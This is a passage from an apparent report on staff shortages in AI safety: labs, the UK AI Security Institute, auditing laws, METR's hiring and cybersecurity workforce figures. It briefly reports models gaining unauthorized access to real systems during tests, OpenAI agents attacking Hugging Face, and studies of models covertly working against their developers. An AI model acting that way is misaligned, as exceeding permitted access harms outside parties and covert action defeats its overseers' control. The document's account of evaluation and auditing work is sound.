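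The effect on the number of security jobs is much less clear. A recruiter quoted in The Indian Express' *One job that is growing in the AI era?* said searches for technical security executives had become more common since the Mythos preview. He reported five to seven times as many as in autumn 2025, but part of that increase probably came before Mythos. In October 2026, *AI security hiring focuses on red-teaming, SOC orchestration and governance* (Geller, 2026) reported hundreds of open AI security jobs, but the count came from a new tracker and includes no comparison with the months before April.

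A rise in software vulnerabilities does not always require more staff. For *The AI security question leaders should be asking instead*, Zorz (2026) interviewed a security leader at the software company Gremlin whose team handled nine times as many vulnerabilities without hiring anyone. Anthropic also met much of its sudden need for staff by moving existing employees. Labs may still need more specialists to design defences and supervise that work, but nobody has shown how many.

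Researchers could repeat Żurek's count for April to September 2026, add data on pay and the time taken to fill jobs, and compare the results with the same months of 2025. This would help to show whether specialists have become harder to find or labs are just hiring more of them.

### Evaluation builders

Evaluation builders increasingly need some of the same security skills. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests, because an outside company's test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic now asks outside testers to check the environment before every evaluation and to have the model look for ways out under close supervision. They should also confirm that the task is possible, since a model given an impossible task may look for a solution elsewhere.

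Żurek's data can't show how many employers want people to build evaluations, because the job board has no tag for that work. The UK's AI Security Institute offers an indirect measure. A third of its 215 posts had the software engineering tag, compared with 12 percent at other public institutions. This suggests that testing models takes many engineers, but it doesn't show that the institute has trouble hiring them.

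The environments Anthropic uses to train its models are better evidence of a shortage. They consist of tasks with automatic scoring, so building them is much like building evaluations. By spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. Software flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to decide about each, and faults appeared faster than staff could fix them. Anthropic stopped making changes for about a month and found problems in over 10 percent of the environments.

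At least one company, Anthropic, was short of people able to judge whether a test measures what it should. It responded partly by rebuilding its review process, so hiring was not the only solution. Evaluations look more promising for newcomers than implementation work, because MATS found that labs will consider outsiders for research posts if they have expertise in evaluating language models.

### Theorists

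Vacancies are least useful for judging the supply of theorists who create new research agendas, since many of them start an organization or apply for a grant instead of taking an advertised job. The field could have too many inexperienced theorists, as MATS thought in 2024, and still have too few good ones, because it is much easier to produce an original but untested idea than an agenda that five other researchers would want to work on.

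Funders could measure this shortage better than employers, by recording whether they have money left after supporting every convincing proposal for a new agenda.

Labs also want some of the same judgement. OpenAI's self-improvement role requires someone who can set priorities when it is hard to tell whether the work is succeeding, but who can also build prototypes quickly. A mathematician who can't prototype quickly would probably fit better at a nonprofit such as Irving's Resolution.

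## Staffing governance, government institutes and auditors

Few people understand both AI and how government works, because people usually learn the two in different jobs. Suppose a legislature is considering a bill that makes AI companies report serious incidents within 15 days. A machine learning researcher might notice that the bill's definition of an incident leaves out an agent that copies itself around the company's own network. A former legislative aide would know who keeps the draft, when the committee votes and which member might sponsor an amendment. Someone with both kinds of knowledge could get the definition corrected before the vote, whereas the researcher alone might send a critique too late.

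People can learn the formal stages of lawmaking by reading, but they mostly learn things like which official can block a proposal, or how much technical detail a minister's office will read, by working in or near government. A limited number of posts offer this experience. Some 15 to 20 fellowships prepare people for AI governance and policy work, and they probably produce several hundred graduates a year, compared with 2,000 or more from research fellowships. At least a few of the governance fellowships accepted fewer people than they had room for, so adding places would not be enough.

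Governance jobs also come with conditions that most research jobs don't have. People who work on American policy generally have to spend much of their time in Washington, and those who work on EU policy in Brussels. Some government posts require citizenship, a security clearance or a degree in law or policy. These conditions shrink an already small pool. Suppose 200 people have the right mix of skills, half could live in Washington, 60 percent are American citizens and 70 percent would accept the pay. If these conditions are unrelated, a Washington employer that requires citizenship can choose from about 42 people (200 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7).

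### Government institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had roughly 100 technical experts in March 2026, according to The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*. McAleese had listed 50 technical staff six months earlier, so AISI either grew very quickly or was already larger than he guessed. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star, gives a total of roughly 100 employees, while Rosa Del Mar's summary of the podcast interview, *Uk Aisi Institutional Capacity And Operating Model* (2026), gives about 200. The larger total is plausible if the newspaper counted only technical staff, but the summary is a weak source.

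AISI staff other than senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year (about $195,000), a little over half of Anthropic's minimum for a research engineer. The AI Security Institute's *Careers* describes technical pay as a civil service base salary plus a "technical talent allowance", which staff can spend as they like. AISI also pays 28.97 percent of the base salary into a pension. A researcher with a base of £80,000 and an allowance of £65,000 would get about £23,000 a year in pension contributions, compared with £42,000 if the whole £145,000 were base salary.

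AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts, and it sponsors their visas. Xander Davies, an American who leads its red team (the staff who try to break through models' safeguards), chose AISI over a technology job in San Francisco. Applicants for non-technical posts must meet the civil service's nationality rules, for example by having Commonwealth citizenship or settled status. The jobs that most need knowledge of government are therefore the hardest to fill from abroad. The EU AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models for the European Commission, is more restricted because the Commission's staff rules normally require EU citizenship.

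Security vetting delays some foreign recruits. The lower levels of British clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest usually requires ten. Not every AISI job needs clearance, so a researcher who has just arrived from abroad could start testing models immediately but might have to wait two years to work on classified threats.

Applicants for technical posts send a CV and a short statement, then take one or two skills tests and have two to four interviews. In October 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) listed eight posts in *Current openings*. At least four were expressions of interest, which let people come forward without a specific vacancy, and one of these was for a research director. AISI's careers page describes its research director and chief scientist as former, and in May it had an interim director. Jade Leung, its chief technology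 officer, became vice-chair in September and took on a second job advising the government's AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). AISI seems to need senior leaders at least as much as it needs more researchers.

Money is probably not what limits AISI's hiring. Mint's *AI oversight* puts AISI's annual budget at about £66 million, and The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government promised another £120 million in October 2026. If each new employee cost £200,000 a year, the extra money could pay for 150 people for four years. AISI will presumably spend much of it on computing and outside research, but it could still afford many more staff than it has.

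Keeping people may be harder. Many of AISI's staff turned down multimillion-dollar offers from AI companies, and some describe their work as a government "tour of duty", which implies they intend to leave. With 100 technical staff who stay for two years on average, AISI would have to hire 50 a year to remain the same size, or 25 if they stayed for four years. A reorganization could also unsettle staff. In July 2026 the government disbanded AISI's parent department, and Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that setting up a new one would take 12 months (Computer Weekly).

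The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has a budget of about $10 million for 2026. If it spent all of that on staff costing $250,000 each, it could employ 40 people and would have nothing left for computing.

### Laws that create work for auditors

Lawmakers increasingly want outsiders to check AI companies' safety work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes the usual argument that companies have good reasons to keep many details secret, and that outsiders would need expert judgement to interpret them anyway. Other industries deal with this by having auditors examine confidential information and publish their conclusions. In AI policy, a private body that does this under a legal scheme is called an independent verification organization.

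The shortage of people for such bodies is the subject of an article by Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*. It describes the Illinois and Massachusetts measures in this table. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) covers California, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the three federal bills:

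| Measure | Main requirement | Who does the checking | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois law | Audits of whether companies keep their own safety promises | Private auditors | Passed in July 2026 |
| California laws | Standards for verification organizations and a registry of evaluators | Private evaluators | Signed in September 2026 |
| Massachusetts bill | Yearly audits, plus catastrophic risk evaluations about every four months | Private auditors | In negotiation in mid-November |
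| FRONTIER Act | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Private auditors | Revised bill, December 2026 |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before a company releases an advanced model | Private auditors | New bill, December 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | Tests before a company uses or releases a model | Government staff inside the companies | Discussion draft, December 2026 |

The measures need different numbers and kinds of people. An auditor in Illinois compares what a company did with what it promised. If the company promised to test each model's ability to help make biological weapons, the auditor looks for the test, its date and its results. The original FRONTIER Act also called for an assessment of whether the largest developers' practices were good enough. An auditor making that assessment has to judge whether the test would have detected a dangerous model, and needs the skills to have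 designed the test.

Companies may need auditors before any of the federal bills pass. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026. Kevin Frazier, a University of Texas law professor who teaches some of the skills auditors need, told Irwin that "the AI universe is a very small one". Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that designs audit standards, called continuous auditing "a really intensive ask", though not an impossible one.

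### How many auditors a scheme would need

To estimate roughly how large the shortage might be, suppose a scheme requires three evaluations a year of each of eight developers, and each evaluation takes 12 people two months. The frequency follows the Massachusetts proposal, and the other numbers are assumptions. The evaluations would take 576 person-months a year (8 × 3 × 12 × 2), or 48 FTE, not counting any annual audits.

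That is six full-time people for each developer. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk staff (CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*). Apollo Research has agreed to put six people inside OpenAI for four months (thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). That is 24 person-months, the same as the example's figure for one evaluation. But Apollo will study only whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. An evaluation that also covered hacking and biological weapons would need more people.

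Some security specialists think six is far too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the firm Suzu Labs says that such a team would spend most of its time keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents. An investigation in the summer of 2026 supports his view. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI after its agents attacked the company Hugging Face. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

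Because the team size is so uncertain, a legislator should look at a range:

| Assumption | Light scheme | Example | Heavy scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 5 | 8 | 12 |
| Evaluations of each per year | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| People per evaluation | 6 | 12 | 20 |
| Months per evaluation | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| FTE needed | 10 | 48 | 180 |
| As a share of McAleese's 604 technical FTE | 2% | 8% | 30% |

If each annual audit takes five people three months, eight audits would need another 10 FTE, bringing the example's total to 58. Adding a quarter for management, training and leave raises the total to about 73, more than twice the 31 people McAleese listed at METR in 2025.

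The number of staff needed also depends on when the evaluations are due. If all eight developers have the same deadlines, the scheme needs 96 people for two months and then none for the next two. Few organizations could afford to keep staff idle for half the year. A regulator could avoid this by splitting the developers into two groups of four with deadlines two months apart, so that the same 48 people could evaluate one group and then the other.

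Funding looks like a smaller obstacle than finding staff. AVERI wanted $13 million to cover 14 staff, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. That is about $930,000 each, and it may be meant to last more than a year. Even if it lasted only one year, 48 people would cost about $45 million a year at that rate. The Great American AI Act, another federal proposal, would provide $100 million a year to examine each developer twice a year, according to thesythesis.ai's *The Auditor*. But no such funding is in place, and states have much smaller budgets.

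### Where the staff could come from

Governments and funders have several ways to deal with the shortage, and some of them mainly buy time. The times in this table are rough estimates:

| Remedy | Time before it helps | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Placement fellowships | A year or more | They produce few people with the technical skill to evaluate models |
| Secondments | Weeks or months | People return to their old employer, which may be an AI company |
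| Special pay scales | Months | Much of the extra pay may attract people from other safety organizations |
| Phased legal duties | Immediately | Some developers go unchecked for longer |
| Government evaluators at first | Months, if a team already exists | The government has to recruit from the same small pool |

Placement fellowships such as Horizon and TechCongress put people with technical knowledge into government, including congressional offices. They are the most direct remedy for the shortage of people who understand both technology and government, because fellows learn how government works by doing the job. They are much less useful for staffing auditors by next summer, because someone who spends a year advising a senator on AI won't have learned to run an audit, even though they will be good at explaining one.

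Secondments work faster because the employee already has the skills. An engineer from a bank's security team could join an auditor for six months, and the bank would get back someone who knows more about AI. Secondments from AI labs are more awkward because the employee may later have to work for a manager whose project failed an evaluation.

Special pay scales have helped AISI recruit, but it still took more than two years from its announcement in November 2023 to reach about 100 technical staff. If an American agency used higher pay to hire METR's evaluators, the number of evaluators in the United States would not increase.

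Legislators can phase in legal duties to match the supply of auditors. In the example, covering three developers takes 18 evaluators. If each evaluator can train one newcomer a year, there will be 36 after the first year, enough for six developers, and all eight could be covered in the third year. The SAFE AI Act instead delays most of its measures by 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider much too long given the pace of AI. Phasing in the duties, starting with the most capable developers, would leave a smaller gap.

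Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, one of that bill's sponsors, told Irwin in the autumn that she wanted government to do some of the work until there were enough private auditors. A government team doesn't have to please customers, and it can use classified information about threats. Opponents expect bureaucracy and politics to slow it down. CAISI would also need far more money, because 48 evaluators at $250,000 each would cost $12 million, more than its budget. For American states, which have little money and no institute like AISI, private auditors are the more realistic choice.

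Auditors could also reduce the number of scarce specialists they need by hiring from other industries. An audit can cover a company's governance and security as well as its models, and experienced auditors, lawyers and security engineers could do much of the governance and security work. If only four people in each team of 12 need to be able to design tests of advanced models, the example needs 16 FTE of these specialists instead of 48. Anthropic is already working with the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Hiring from other industries would probably do more than any new fellowship to make an early start possible, provided that the specialists lead the technical work.

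### Auditors who come from the labs

The people best able to examine a lab have often worked at one, so they may be reluctant to criticize former colleagues or a future employer. thesythesis.ai argues that this applies to every qualified examiner, because checking advanced AI takes the same skills as building it. That claim is too strong for audits of security or governance, but it fairly describes many people who can judge a model's training.

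An auditor's shares in a lab are the easiest conflict of interest to remove. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. But selling can be very expensive. Anthropic's value rose from about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 to a possible $900 billion in May 2026, so someone who sold $10,000 of shares at the lower value would have given up more than $2 million, ignoring dilution from later share issues. A rule that made all auditors sell would put off some good candidates, though letting them keep shares in a company they audit is hard to defend.

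Who pays an auditor may matter more than where the auditor used to work. In California, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan has pointed out that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the researcher Keller Scholl compares this to the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid rating agencies to assess packages of loans and could switch to a more generous competitor. Auditors who have never worked at a lab would face the same pressure to be lenient to keep a client.

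Companies can also limit what auditors learn. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with the research groups METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of each group's team and choose which employees they meet. CNBC reported, in an article reprinted by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), that OpenAI had dismissed three employees in October. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI says the three broke its rules on sensitive information. Even if OpenAI is right, other employees may now be more careful about talking to auditors.

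Anthropic responds to such worries by saying that an evaluator needs expertise, financial and operational independence, enough access, and freedom to publish. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can say publicly if it thinks a redaction was unjustified. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks.

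The comparison with bank examiners is a good argument for having experts on site, but examiners work for a regulator, and a bank can't send them away. Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily and could decide not to renew it. Freedom to publish makes it harder to hide a bad result, but it doesn't stop a company from choosing a more lenient evaluator next time.

Hiring only from nonprofits would not settle the dispute over independence either. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been criticized for close ties to effective altruism. Teams that also include people from accounting, security and universities would be less open to either complaint.

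A law could let auditors hire from the labs and still protect their independence. A regulator could collect fees from the developers and assign an auditor to each, so that no company could choose the most lenient one. Former lab employees would have to sell their shares and could not audit their old employer for two years. In a scheme with eight developers, a former employee of one could still audit the other seven.

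## Growing a safety organization quickly

Plans for outside audits depend on a few small organizations, especially METR, becoming several times larger within a few years. An organization that grows from five people to 50 has to change how it works at least twice, partly because each manager can supervise only so many people. If nobody manages more than six people, a founder can run a group of up to seven alone. One layer of managers under the founder raises the limit to 43 (1 + 6 + 36), and a larger organization needs a second layer. Fifteen people need at least two managers besides the founder, and 50 need at least eight.

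Nobody seems to have compared safety organizations systematically as they grew, so this table is a rough guide based on the arithmetic and a handful of cases:

| Staff | Post to fill next | What the founder must stop doing | What goes wrong if hiring runs ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | An operations generalist | Payroll, contracts, visas and accounts | Each new researcher adds administration that other researchers have to do |
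| 15 | A research or engineering manager, then someone to run recruitment | Managing every researcher and reading every application | Newcomers wait for decisions that only the founder can make |
| 50 | A chief operating officer and heads of teams | Approving each project and hire | Teams duplicate work and apply different standards |

If everyone in a five-person organization spends half a day a week on administration, that adds up to half a job, which a part-time employee or a contractor can do. At ten people it is a full-time job, and a founder who has put off hiring someone for it will probably be doing much of it.

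Once an organization has 15 staff, its founder can no longer follow every project closely. Employers told MATS that their need for managers became strong as they approached 20 staff. The first managers usually keep doing some technical work. METR's *Engineering Lead*, an early job advertisement, described a role that combined technical design and code review with hiring and management. That mix suits a small group, but someone who manages six engineers and is recruiting six more will have little time to review code.

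By the time an organization has 50 people, staff need to know who can make a final decision. Rethink Priorities grew from two people to more than 60 in about six years, or roughly 76 percent a year, under two chief executives, and then chose one of them to lead alone (Rethink Priorities, 2024). The other stayed to work on AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) formally separated strategy from daily management. Nate Soares had concentrated on strategy for years while a colleague handled much of the management, and the change gave that colleague more authority. Neither organization has published evidence that the change made it work better, but both had senior people who already knew the organization well enough to take over management.

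### How METR grew

Beth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 and started what became METR as a project at another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. Emma Abele, whose background was in fluid mechanics and education, joined as chief of staff in March 2023. According to METR's staff profile *Emma Abele*, she gradually took over growing and managing the team. She later became executive director and Barnes became head of research, as METR announced at the time.

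The arrangement relieved the founder of much of the management but relied heavily on one person, Abele. She has been on leave since February 2025, though she still advises METR, and Barnes is chief executive again. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes hiring an experienced chief operating officer between March and June 2026, more than a year after Abele's leave began. Other staff presumably shared the work in the meantime. An organization of this size would be safer with two people who could run it.

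METR had about 25 staff when it advertised for an operations lead with five to eight years' experience, and it told applicants that many of its processes were "not figured out" (METR's *Operations Lead*). Someone who starts that job at that size has to build a system for contracts or expenses while everyone is already relying on a makeshift one. METR has also advertised for a head of people to plan recruitment, grade work tests, help new staff settle in and support managers (METR's *Head of People*). A head of people can take a lot of work off a founder, but the founder should still help choose the first few managers.

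Safety organizations need to attend to security while they are still small. METR (2026) reports that outsiders attacked its systems twice that year. In March, attackers stole a key for running publicly available models. METR investigated with security consultants and believes the attackers got no sensitive information in either case. But its researchers have studied unreleased models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and after a worse breach METR could lose the access its work depends on. An evaluator that holds sensitive information about unreleased models probably needs its own security specialist well before it has 50 staff.

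### Why METR cannot hire faster

In summer 2026 Barnes told Business Insider that METR had raised plenty of money but was struggling to hire enough researchers. It had about 35 staff and was offering up to $503,000 a year, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. A Chinese account of the interview, 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), reports that Barnes ideally wanted a team many times larger. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, said the shortage limited how many questions the team could study, particularly about models' internal reasoning.

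METR's finances support Barnes's claim. It has since secured about $71 million in commitments over six months. If each employee costs $500,000 a year, including overheads, that would pay for 35 people for four years or 70 people for two. AI companies also give METR free use of their models, which lowers its computing costs. METR refuses donations from employees of frontier labs to protect its independence, so it will not benefit directly if Anthropic's staff start giving away their shares.

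Hiring seems to have been slow. McAleese listed 31 technical staff at METR in 2025, so unless his estimate was too high, a total of 35 the following summer would mean hardly any growth. In late November 2026, METR's website listed 25 technical and seven operations staff in addition to its leaders and policy staff, which suggests the total had risen a little since the interview.

METR has also raised its pay. Its earlier advertisement, *(Senior) Research Engineer / Research Scientist*, offered $250,000 to $450,000. By March 2026, its *Member of Technical Staff* advertisement offered $285,548 to $503,116, or 12 to 14 percent more. Its bonus for referring a successful candidate rose from $5,000 to $21,000. An organization that raises pay and still cannot fill its posts fits the economist's description of a shortage better than most employers in the field, although METR may only have been keeping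 up with salaries at the labs.

METR's March advertisement named four main research streams and described one, measuring what frontier models can do, as "currently paused". METR was mainly hiring people to run and improve its existing evaluations. A lack of staff is a plausible explanation for the pause, but the advertisement gave no reason.

Demand for METR's time has grown since then. Six METR researchers now work inside Anthropic, about a sixth of the staff METR had in the summer. Jacob Krell argues in Global Security Mag that this number should rise as models become more capable. If every major lab wanted a team of that size, METR would have few people left to develop new tests.

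METR's hiring standards also affect how fast it can grow. According to its careers page, its process can include a coding test, take-home tests, interviews and a paid in-person trial, typically lasting two days. If METR hired 35 people in a year and gave three finalists for each post a two-day trial, with one researcher looking after each finalist, the trials would take 210 days of researchers' time (35 × 3 × 2), most of one researcher's working year. A recruiter could organize the trials, but researchers would still have to judge the work.

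An organization can save some of this effort by hiring people who have already worked for it. In its early days, METR employed research assistants and found this useful for judging whether it and the assistants suited each other. Many of them became full-time researchers. In 2026 METR gave full-time jobs to some of its best infrastructure contractors. It also recruited from leading PhD programmes.

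METR does not seem to have published how many finalists fail its trials or turn down its offers. If most fail, higher pay would help only by attracting better applicants. If many decline, METR could ask whether they wanted shares, a job in another city or more say over their research. Its president, Chris Painter, thinks that more lab employees might join if governments set up clear regulations, and that the field could then grow very quickly. Even if he is right about recruitment, newcomers would still need supervisors.

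### Operations staff and other generalists

METR has about one operations employee for every 3.6 technical staff. At that ratio, an evaluation organization with 100 technical staff would need about 28 operations staff, not counting policy staff or managers. Funders who pay for more researchers should expect to pay for more generalists too.

Two training organizations reported that, for many non-research posts, at most five of the hundreds of applicants were suitable. They expected candidates to have commitment, general competence and knowledge of the field. Whether the shortage is real depends largely on how many posts need all three.

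How much an operations hire needs to know about AI safety at the start depends on the job. Suppose 400 people apply for a post, 20 of them have done similar work well elsewhere, and three of those 20 also know AI safety. If the job is to run payroll, manage an office and hire immigration lawyers, the employer can choose from all 20 and explain the field in the first few weeks. If the job is to negotiate with a lab over what evaluators may publish, only the three can start at once. Even then, the employer might do better with an excellent negotiator who spends two months learning about AI than with a poor negotiator who knows the field.

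Many jobs combine ordinary operational work with a need to care about the mission. METR wanted an operations lead who cared about catastrophic risk from AI and had worked at a start-up, but the duties included managing contractors and answering staff's questions. Caring about the mission can matter here because an operations lead in a small group makes many decisions that nobody else checks. But caring about the mission doesn't require knowing the technical arguments, and employers that confuse these requirements will reject people they could use.

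Critics of the field's hiring, including experienced professionals who could not tell what employers wanted, complain about vague job descriptions and reliance on personal contacts. These practices are especially hard on applicants with no published research, who have little other evidence of their ability to show employers who don't know them.

METR's advertisements partly support both criticisms. It merged its researcher vacancies into a single post for "member of technical staff", which saves people from applying twice but makes it harder to tell which vacancy they might fill. Its $21,000 referral bonus rewards people for recommending those they already know. But METR also encouraged people with unusual backgrounds to apply and wrote that it would rather read more applications than miss someone promising. Referrals become a serious problem when an employer stops reading the other applications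 carefully.

Employers could easily make their job advertisements less vague by describing what the new person should have achieved after six months. An operations manager at a hospital can judge whether to apply from "Cut the time between an offer and a first day at work from ten weeks to four", but not from "Thrives in a fast-moving environment". An employer that cannot name such an achievement may not yet know what it wants the person to do, and should probably work that out before it advertises.

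### Moving staff inside a lab

Large companies can expand safety work without hiring anyone. In spring 2026, Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, more than four times as many people as METR employed. If they did this work for three months on average, they contributed about 37 person-years (150 × 3/12), roughly what METR's whole staff does in a year.

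Outside recruitment could not have worked as fast. The engineers already had accounts, contracts and the company's trust, and they knew which changes would break its products. They came from product teams, so no other safety employer lost anyone. A nonprofit that wanted 150 engineers would have to find them one at a time and persuade each to leave another job.

Transfers don't provide everything that outside hiring does. A product engineer can restrict access to customer data without much extra training, but may not know how to test whether a model is hiding its aims. Temporary staff also leave, while safeguards need continuing maintenance. If only a tenth of the 150 jobs continued, Anthropic would still need 15 permanent staff. Transferred employees also still work for the company, so they cannot replace outside evaluators.

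OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out within four years how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. The team combined existing alignment staff with researchers from elsewhere in the company, and OpenAI recruited more from outside.

The team had senior leaders, staff who knew OpenAI's models and the promise of a fifth of the company's computing power, which should have helped it grow quickly. But when Jan Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Adding researchers would have done little for a team that could not run the experiments it had already planned. Ilya Sutskever, who had led the team with Leike, left the same week, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other research groups.

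In both cases the company's executives decided how long the work would continue. Anthropic tied the end of the transfer to results by setting criteria for when product teams could return. That is probably better protection than a promise of resources over four years, although Anthropic also decided whether a team had met the criteria. An outside evaluator could check that decision and ask a lab every few months how many people and how much computing power its safety teams have.

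### Competition for staff

Base salaries at METR are close to those at the labs. METR's range is roughly $286,000 to $503,000, and Anthropic has advertised $350,000 to $500,000 for research engineers. The remaining gap, as Painter pointed out, is in shares, which METR cannot offer and which could be worth far more than the salary to someone who joined Anthropic early. Most nonprofits cannot match the salary either, so METR's experience is weak evidence of how many people would work for much less.

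Some researchers move between AI companies and safety organizations, or from one safety organization to another. METR's *Daniel Ziegler* describes his three years at OpenAI and two at Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, before he led METR's research on AI agents. He has since left METR, and Barnes lists him among the experienced safety researchers now at Anthropic. Ryan Greenblatt was chief scientist at Redwood in May 2026, according to Forethought's *Ryan Greenblatt*, and by late November METR listed him among its technical staff.

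Some people leave lab safety teams because they no longer trust the companies. Rai (2026) reports in *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* that Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August but stayed in the field by joining METR. He said that a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing, and that he wanted to keep people informed from the outside. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in early September with a similar warning about the race to build self-improving systems.

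Others move from safety organizations to labs. After the Hugging Face attack, a researcher who had spent about 1.7 years at METR joined OpenAI to measure how far AI systems were speeding up AI research. He thought he could do this better with OpenAI's data, though he believed the average research engineer should choose METR over a lab. Critics replied that a good model of self-improvement would mainly help OpenAI achieve it. One also worried that evaluators who hope for a job at a lab have a reason to write reports the lab likes. The researcher said he would probably quit or change teams if OpenAI did not let his team publish anything meaningful within four to six months.

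METR has faced criticism for taking people from other safety work. Barnes has said that only two or three of its employees held full-time technical safety jobs before they joined, and that she considers this when hiring because she doesn't want to draw people away from other good work. A critic named 14 METR staff members, including Barnes, who had long been part of the AI safety community and would probably have worked on something related without METR.

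Barnes and the critic were counting different people. Barnes left out people METR had hired from university, and those who had worked on grants, policy or operations. The critic included them, partly because he valued them more highly than many technical researchers. Barnes accepted that she had overstated her claim at first, but not that METR had done much harm. She contrasted METR with Anthropic and named 30 people there who had worked on safety elsewhere, most of them for several years at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The critic agreed that Anthropic had taken many more technical researchers than METR.

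Neither count shows what the field lost, because that depends on what each person would otherwise have done and on who replaced them. In a hypothetical case, METR hires ten researchers, all productive from the start. Each one who comes from another safety employer leaves a post empty for six months, and then a newcomer who is half as productive fills it for the rest of the year. The old employer loses 0.75 person-years for each departure. If two of the ten come from safety employers, the field gains 8.5 person-years in the first year (10 − 2 × 0.75), and if all ten do, it gains 2.5.

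Even that smaller gain depends on the replacements coming from outside the field. If the old employers recruit from other safety groups, those groups then have vacancies too, and the gain shrinks further until somebody hires a newcomer. The calculation also treats all the jobs as equally valuable. A move to a much more valuable job can help the field even if nobody fills the old one.

The critic's test is therefore too strict for junior hires. A graduate whom METR hires might well have joined another safety group, but that group can choose from hundreds of applicants whom fellowships have rejected. Replacing a chief scientist could take years. Before making an offer to a senior person, METR or any other safety employer could ask them who would take over their work and how long that would take. If a whole team would stop working, the employer might do better to pay for part of the person's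 time or to fund the team where it is.

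## Learning from cybersecurity and other fields

There are few records of shortages in AI safety, but people in some older fields have argued about theirs for decades. Cybersecurity is the closest in subject, and its main professional body published a shortage figure for years before dropping it. Biomedical research and engineering are less similar, but in both, a surge in money or demand has attracted more trainees than employers could later use.

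### How ISC2 calculated a gap of 4.8 million

ISC2, a nonprofit that certifies security professionals, used to estimate how many more of them the world needed. ISC2's *Global Cybersecurity Workforce Prepares for an AI-Driven World* (2024) put this workforce gap at about 4.8 million people, nearly as many as the 5.5 million it thought were already in the field. The calculation is:

gap = (staff employers would like over the next year − current staff) − (people entering the field − people leaving it)

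Suppose a country has 100,000 security staff and its employers would like 130,000. Over the year, 8,000 people enter the field and 5,000 leave, so the gap shrinks to 27,000 (30,000 − 3,000). But if employers can fund only 104,000 posts, just 1,000 of those will be unfilled (4,000 − 3,000).

ISC2 based its estimate of how many security workers organizations want largely on an online survey of 15,852 people who work in security. Respondents reported how short-staffed their teams were and how many people it would take to keep their organizations secure. ISC2 scaled up the answers with American business statistics, then used the American estimate as a baseline for other countries. Only 23 percent of respondents made final hiring decisions, and a quarter had no influence over hiring.

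ISC2 warned that its workforce gap figure does not estimate job openings, and argued that an organization needs the same number of security staff whether or not it can pay them. The gap could therefore grow by 19 percent in a year when 25 percent of respondents reported layoffs in their security teams and 38 percent reported hiring freezes. ISC2 also found that, among respondents with a staff shortage, 39 percent named a lack of budget as the biggest cause and 35 percent named a lack of qualified people.

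Another weakness of the global total is that ISC2 counted China and India in the gap but left them out of the workforce for lack of reliable data. About 71 percent of the gap was in Asia and the Pacific. Adding the gap to the workforce to get the number of workers the world needs therefore mixes two sets of countries. ASIS, an association of security managers, repeats a version of this sum, 10.2 million. Outside Asia and the Pacific, the gap was 31 percent of the workforce, compared with 87 percent worldwide.

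Estimates of the number of unfilled cybersecurity jobs vary widely. *Artificial Intelligence and Entry-Level Cybersecurity Jobs* (Ross, 2025) lists four estimates between 2.8 and 4.8 million and concludes that nobody knows the number. The lowest matches the estimate by the consulting firm BCG (2024), which counted 7.1 million workers and 2.8 million unfilled jobs.

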